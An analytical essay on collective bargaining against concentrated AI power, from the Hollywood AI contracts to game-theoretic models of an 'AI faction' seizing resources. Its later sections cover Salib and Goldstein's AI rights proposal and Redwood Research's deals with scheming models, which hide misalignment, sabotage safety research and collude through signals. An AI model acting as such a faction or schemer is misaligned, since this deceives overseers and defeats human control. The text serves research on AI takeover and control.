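Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University, and won minimum staffing for writers' rooms and rules on the use of AI. According to the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, studios must tell writers when material the studios provide comes from AI, and they can't force writers to use AI tools. Actors also went on strike that summer. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, says the 118-day strike gave its negotiators the leverage to win more than $1 billion in new pay and benefits, along with its first AI protections, which require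 consent and payment.

Writers and actors are fairly interchangeable, so by Olson's argument and the example of the ten holders, they should have had trouble staying together. Several things probably helped them do so. The unions represented most of the people the studios would have wanted to hire, which left few outsiders to replace them. Members also got health and pension benefits that they could lose by leaving. And the contracts set minimum rates, so a sought-after writer could bargain for more without breaking with the union. OPEC's quotas, by contrast, held back its fastest-growing members.

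The 2026 renewals came without a strike. Fortune (2026) reports that the writers reached an agreement within weeks. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports a ratification vote of 4,282 to 456. A large part of the gains went to the writers' health plan, which had been in difficulty. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* puts the studios' contributions to the plan at $280 million.

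The writers kept the 2023 AI rules and gained a little. According to Screen Daily, studios must give the guild written notice if they license writers' scripts to train AI systems, and the guild can then ask to discuss payment. This lets the writers negotiate but not refuse. They could hardly have withheld the scripts anyway, because the studios usually own the copyright.

The actors went further in one respect, since their new contract lets producers use a wholly artificial performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital copy of one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The union expects this to keep such performers rare. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the contract provides for arbitration on this point, so arbitrators may decide what the phrase means. It also reports that 91.4 percent of voters approved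 the deal on a turnout of 19.3 percent, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it.

Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, and the writers' runs until May 2030, according to the WGA. The longer term gave the industry stability, but it makes another strike over AI unlikely before then, however much the technology changes. During the 2023 strike, the actor and writer Justine Bateman, whom Park and Tegmark quote, urged colleagues to commit fully because they would not have the same leverage three years later. The modest AI terms of 2026 fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that members worried more about health insurance.

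The contracts bind only the studios that signed them. A company that made films entirely with AI and employed no union members could ignore the rules. Park and Tegmark, following Bateman, think the studios misjudged their own position, because AI video companies threaten them as well and they might have done better as allies of the unions.

### Publishers, musicians and authors

News publishers have behaved more like the ten holders. They could withhold permission to use their articles, although AI companies had already copied many of them. The Associated Press made a deal with OpenAI in 2023, and Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp followed over the next year. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft instead, and later sold a licence to Amazon. The publishers who signed got money and, in some cases, links to their articles. Small local papers mostly got nothing, since an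 AI company that had licensed several large publishers had little reason to pay for another account of the same events.

In June 2024 the three largest record companies together sued two makers of AI music, Suno and Udio. By the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both, each on its own terms.

Collecting societies, which license songs on behalf of many writers and composers, are harder to split. Their members have generally assigned them the relevant rights, so a company can't easily bypass a society by approaching songwriters one at a time. Sweden's society, STIM, began offering a collective licence for AI training in September 2025. Two months later its German counterpart, GEMA, won a court ruling against OpenAI over the use of song lyrics. Musicians outside the societies don't benefit from the licence or the ruling.

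Authors have used a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. Everyone in the class was included unless they opted out, so nobody had to be recruited. This largely avoids the free-rider problem, but it requires a court. Authors whose books weren't on the list got nothing, and the settlement gave no one the power to refuse future training on their books, which the judge had already ruled was fair use if the books were lawfully bought.

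### Employees and states

People who build AI could withhold labor that the companies would find hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days, and most of its members left. It was easy for the employees to stay united because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and they wanted their boss back. They did not ask for any limit on AI, and nobody outside the company had a say.

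In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees changed what their own company did without stopping the work. AI researchers have leverage over their employer because they are scarce, but rival companies can take on the work they refuse.

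Among states, the most important joint refusal has been over chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of advanced chip-making machines to China. For some equipment, American restrictions alone would have sent Chinese buyers to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The three countries were trying to slow China down, not to win a price. But the refusal began to look like bargaining over price in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip in return for 25 percent.

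The allies had no share in either arrangement, although Dutch and Japanese companies had also given up Chinese sales. A bloc's leader can make a separate deal too, and is often the member best placed to do so because the other side wants its goods most. An AI faction trying to break a chip embargo might do better to approach the US government than the Dutch one.

### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes a permanent bloc of journalists, researchers, artists and other people who produce information. It argues that competition pushes the price of information toward zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Producers have earned a living only because there were obstacles to copying information or using the copies, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting what a document implies.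 AI makes that extraction easier, which leaves more of the value with whoever has the computing power to use the information.

Under the proposal, producers would form industry-wide joint ventures and appoint trusted intermediaries to negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting, and what the companies could do with the resulting systems. Researchers would develop ways to estimate how much each body of data contributes to a system, to give both sides a rough basis for setting prices. Producers would also publish in ways that stop companies from getting the same material outside the agreement. This is the hardest part, because if two members publish similar articles, a company needs only one of them, and a single leak can supply every company.

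The intermediaries would also be delegates, with the disadvantages Yoo and Sethi found. A large syndicate that left every decision to a small office might get worse terms than one whose members voted on each licence, and its smaller contributors might fare worst.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle, because the exemption for unions covers employees, while freelance writers and publishers count as businesses. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the rights to consultation and collective bargaining in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a basis for negotiating how employers use AI. These rights mainly protect workers, although 2022 European Commission guidelines also allow some self-employed people to bargain collectively.

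The proposal therefore calls for competition authorities in the United States, Canada and Europe to state that such joint ventures are lawful, or to create a "safe harbor" for them. It also mentions an American doctrine named after *Parker v. Brown*. In that 1943 case, the Supreme Court decided that federal antitrust law did not stop a state, California, from keeping part of the raisin crop off the market to hold up the price.

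California's scheme bound all the raisin growers in the area, even unwilling ones, so it dealt with free riders and separate deals as well as antitrust. A state could in principle do the same for its journalists or musicians. But California grew nearly all of America's raisins, and no state produces more than a small part of what an AI system can learn from. A government that imposed such a scheme alone would mostly send buyers elsewhere, and a faction could offer a good price to the first government that stayed out.

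## Making an agreement last while AI power grows

A strike costs both sides money, so a union and an employer who could foresee the final terms should agree to them beforehand. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares war to this puzzle of why strikes happen. One answer, which Goldstein gives for humans and AI, is that the two sides misjudge each other's strength. But a human bloc and an AI faction that knew everything about each other could still fail to settle if the faction was gaining power and nobody could make it keep its promises.

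### Why the rising side cannot promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might fight when both would prefer a settlement. They may hide information about their strength, they may be fighting over something indivisible, or they may be unable to commit to the terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. The parties could toss a coin for the prize and avoid fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

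The commitment problem gets worse when power shifts quickly. The side that is strong today gives up the chance to use its strength in return for later payments, which the other side will want to stop making once it is stronger. If the shift is large and fast enough, Powell concludes, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise, and the declining side foresees this and uses its power while it still can. Powell (2004) identified the same cause in models of coups, secessionist wars and wars between states. In all of them, the rising side had limited resources to pay with and could not bind itself to future payments, and the situation was changing fast.

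Write V for everything the two sides could share from now on if they stayed at peace, H for what humans could secure by using their power now, F for what the faction could secure by using its power now, and F′ for what it could secure next period. As before, δ is the value of next period's gains relative to this period's. Next period the faction will not accept less than F′, so the most it can credibly leave to humans is V − δF′. Humans do better by acting now if

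H + δF′ > V.

In words, what the declining side can take today and what the rising side will be able to take tomorrow add up to more than there is. Subtracting H and F from both sides gives the form in which Powell interprets the condition:

δF′ − F > V − (H + F).

Peace fails when the faction's power grows by more than a fight would waste.

### A deal over three periods

Suppose a bloc controls a site that yields 12 to a faction in each of three periods. The faction can seize the site for one period at a time, at a cost that falls from 8 to 4 to 1 as the faction grows stronger. If seizure is an outside option, the price in each period is 6 or the cost of seizure, whichever is lower.

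| Period | Cost of seizure | Price if renegotiated | Price if fixed at the start | What the faction saves by breaking the fixed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | 11 | 18 | 7 |

The faction keeps the fixed terms only if it would lose at least 2 by breaking them in the second period and at least 5 by breaking them in the third. If the penalty is a single sum that it forfeits the first time it breaks them, that sum must be at least 7 in the second period, because no penalty would remain for the third.

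The faction has no reason to accept these terms unless humans can do something about its growth, because it keeps 25 of the 36 units by renegotiating and only 18 under the fixed price. Suppose that in the first period humans could shut the faction down for good and sell the site's output to an ordinary company for 6 a period. They would get 18, minus the cost of the shutdown. From the second period on, the faction can secure 8 and then 11, a total of 19, so it can credibly leave humans at most 17, by handing over the whole 12 in the first period and then paying 4 and 1.

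If humans lose 2 in a shutdown, their payoff from it is 16, and the faction can avoid one by giving them a little over 11 in the first period. If they lose nothing, their payoff is 18, and they will shut the faction down. The two sides then end up with 18 instead of the 36 they could have shared. The faction would have done much better by binding itself to give humans 19, so a rising faction may want an enforcement device as much as humans do.

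Humans have more bargaining power if using the site is what makes the faction stronger. Suppose the cost of seizure stays at 8 until the faction has used the site for one period. If humans refused to sell in the first period, they would get 0, 6 and 4 over the three periods, only one unit less in total than if they sold throughout. The faction would get 14 instead of 25. Splitting the gains from an immediate deal equally would set the first price at 11, but the faction would seize the site rather than pay more than 8, so the price is 8 instead of 6. A bloc that sells power or chips to a growing faction should charge extra for the growth these supplies make possible.

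A faction's good behaviour in the first period would reveal little about how it would behave in the third. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models have every reason to keep the peace, since peace lets them go on growing. They also observe that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising, so humans could not count on a rising faction to stay peaceful early on.

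### What could hold a faction to its terms

Courts could impose a penalty of 7 as long as the state could collect it. They routinely penalize rich companies, because the state can reach a company's bank accounts, buildings and directors. A faction that could seize a guarded site for 1 could probably also keep its other assets from the state without much trouble. Courts therefore enforce terms well in the first period, when the faction has no reason to break them, and badly in the third.

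Reputation can enforce an agreement without a court. If a faction broke its word to one bloc, other blocs might demand payment in advance. But this hurts the faction only while it still wants deals with humans, and in the last period of the example there are no more deals to lose. Other factions might also keep trusting it, as European governments kept signing treaties with one another while breaking treaties with the peoples they colonized.

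A deposit has to be worth at least 7 to the faction, and humans must be able to keep it. Money in a bank or machines in a warehouse would be as easy to seize in the third period as the site. A transfer in advance is safer if the faction hands over something it can't take back. For example, once it has published the formula for a vaccine, people have the vaccine whatever happens next. But the faction can hand over only so much early, which is why scarce resources are part of Powell's explanation.

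Humans could also lease, rather than sell, something else that the faction needs, so that they keep control of it. If withdrawing cooling water would leave the faction 5 worse off in the third period, the terms hold. But as a faction becomes stronger and more self-sufficient, it becomes able to seize the site with little loss, and the water would also give humans less leverage. Devices that destroy an asset could remain effective for longer than control over its use, if the faction could not disable them.

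A rival faction would be the guarantor least affected by the power gap between AI and humans. If Y threatened to do 5 units of damage to X for breaking the agreement, the threat would work however weak humans became, as long as Y kept up with X. But Y would need a reason to act. X saves 5 by breaking the terms in the third period, so it could offer Y up to 5 to do nothing. Humans lose the same 5, so they could offer Y at most 5 to enforce the terms. Y could collect most of the money by making X and humans bid against each other, or it could reach a wider settlement with X. Humans could rely on Y only if it had its own reasons for wanting X restrained.

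Finally, the parties could divide the agreement into many small trades and settle each as it happened. Neither would lose much if the other cheated once, and each would have a reason not to cheat, since doing so could end the later trades.

### Rights for AI systems

*AI rights for human safety*, by Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, bases its argument on small trades. In the 2026 version, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, they consider a misaligned AI of roughly human-level power. Under present law the AI is a company's property. The company would prefer a system whose goals overlap 80 percent with its own to one whose goals overlap 40 percent, so it would shut down or retrain the worse one, and the state would enforce its right to do so. An AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first, and humans who expected a strike would have a reason to act before the AI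 did.

Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attack is profitable, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both attack wastes the most. The same thing happens even if the AI's power is not growing. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's finding that an advantage to whoever strikes first works like a large, rapid shift in power, since a side that holds back gives the advantage to its opponent.

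Salib and Goldstein reject several simpler remedies. Threats of punishment won't deter an AI that already expects humans to destroy it. No court could enforce a pact not to attack, because none would survive a successful attack. A legal right not to be deleted might work with the payoffs above. If humans who exploited the AI had to leave it 1,500 of their 5,000, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would still get 3,500, more than by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, humans couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it would need and keep 3,000 themselves. Humans would also lose whatever the right gave the AI, so they would be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger.

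Salib and Goldstein favor letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and both sides would gain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each party, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. From then on, neither side wants to attack if it expects the other to keep trading, but mutual attack remains possible because a party that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems, giving up that advantage to signal that humans intend to trade.

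The arithmetic depends on how the parties value the future. Salib and Goldstein say that including discounting would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The argument holds only if trades are frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could take.

The model also assumes that the attacker earns nothing after winning. If an AI could make 2 per round on its own, trade would need 5,000 rounds to match the payoff from attacking, and if it could make 3, trade would never catch up. But the model understates the value of peace by not counting the resources that traders already hold. If each side also kept the 3,000 that it gets when both leave each other alone, 667 trades would be enough.

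Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights fail if people have nothing to sell. They argue that comparative advantage can keep human work valuable to a far superior AI as long as the AI is short of something that people don't use. An AI short of advanced chips would hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need such chips to live. An AI short of energy would take the power supply and let people starve. A bloc that owns power stations would thus have the most leverage when the AI is short of energy, which is also when trade gives people the least protection.

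They also accept that an AI could use its earnings to become too strong to need the bargain. They propose making its rights conditional on duties, such as reporting how it uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation gave the AI, because a violation might cause no immediate harm. Humans could also build a system that would cripple production of advanced chips after a takeover, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. All of these measures except the last depend on the AI obeying courts, which becomes less certain as its power grows.

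Salib and Goldstein think there is little risk in granting AIs rights too soon, because people would unite to withdraw them after a frightening attack. But a faction that was still growing would have good reason to avoid such an attack.

The proposal seems more likely to preserve peace than to preserve terms that favor humans. In the last period of the earlier example, seizing the site would cost the faction 1, so it will pay only 1 for it. Trade continues, but humans get almost nothing. Hard bargaining could also endanger the peace. If a bloc took 4 of the 6 units that each trade produces and left the AI 2, the AI would need 2,500 trades before trading was worth more than attacking. A bloc might have to accept less than it could get so that the AI keeps trading.

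### Paying misaligned AI systems to cooperate

Humans would have a stronger bargaining position with AI systems that are misaligned but still weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a system that hides its misalignment from its developer and has less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system controls too little to count as an AI faction, but its actions could affect whether its successors become one.

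Such a system would expect its developer to replace it soon. It could sabotage safety research in the hope that a more powerful successor would take over and reward it. But the successor might have different goals, and the two could not make a deal beforehand. Humans already exist and can make an offer, which Redwood Research considers their great advantage.

The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, report security holes and reveal any signals it used to collude with other systems. The trustees would hold most of the money until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its promises. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless. The delay also gives the AI a stake in humans remaining in control, since humans will pay it.

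The commitment problem is now reversed, because once the AI has confessed, it has nothing left to withhold and has to worry that humans won't pay. If it would accept a guaranteed payment of 1 but thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of being paid, humans must offer 4. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large offer might make the AI suspicious.

The AI would have good reason to be suspicious. Researchers regularly place AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave, and a fake offer would be an effective way to expose a misaligned one. Alexa Pan, a researcher at Redwood, makes this point in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* The AI would also forget the negotiation by default, while the humans could keep everything it had revealed.

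Redwood Research suggests that developers could improve their credibility by guaranteeing the AI's privacy during talks, setting up the foundation and its funds in advance, and paying immediately whenever an AI can prove its cooperation on the spot. According to Transformer, Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed honesty policies under which a developer would tag its genuine offers, never use that tag falsely, and compensate AI systems it had deceived for a safety test. A drawback is that many safety tests depend on deception.

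Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus to see whether it would stop the model from deceiving them. They let Claude object to tasks it didn't want to do, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on AI welfare. This suggests that a system may respond to an offer without caring about the payment, and Claude was in no position to hold out for more.

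Three further problems bear on larger deals:

- A promise by one running copy of a model may not bind the others. Redwood Research would train the model on documents describing the deal, but is unsure how well this would work.
- Paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage more of it. Transformer imagines an AI that schemes, keeps the proof and sells it for $5,000 apiece.
- Salib told Transformer that confessing might be a bad bargain for the AI even if humans paid, because the developer could then modify it or refuse to deploy it. It would lose whatever it might have achieved by staying in use.

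### What a bloc adds to a promise

A single developer's promises to an AI could fail if the developer went bankrupt, changed its leadership or lost its lead to a rival that had promised nothing. A bloc that included all the leading developers, or the states that regulate them, could make promises that outlasted any one company. It could also give an AI property rights that a court would defend, which no company can grant by itself. Redwood Research lists such rights among the ways to make payment credible.

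A bloc's rules for releasing money would strongly affect whether it paid what it owed. Suppose ten members jointly hold a payment, and each is 80 percent likely to honour it, independently of the others. The chance of payment is about 97 percent if any six can release it, but about 11 percent if all ten must agree. A bloc that gave every member a veto to get better terms, as in Konrad and Cusack's model, would need a different rule for making payments.

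Members' views would also tend to change together, after an election or a frightening incident. If a bloc has a 2 percent chance each year of voting to cancel a payment due in twenty years, the AI should value the promise at about two thirds of its face value. The bloc could reduce this risk by putting the money beyond its own reach at the start, but it would then have less leverage over an AI that broke its side of the deal.

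Organizing can also create the kind of power shift that Powell warns about. In the three-period example, owners who could not act together could not shut the faction down, so it could pay them 11 in total. A bloc able to shut it down at a cost of 2 could get 16. A faction that saw such a bloc forming would be losing bargaining power and might attack before the members were ready. The bloc could make an early attack less attractive by making a binding commitment, before it had the power to shut the faction down, to leave the faction a share worth more than it could expect from a fight. For the commitment to be believed, the bloc would need the same escrow accounts and outside guarantors that it would want from the faction.
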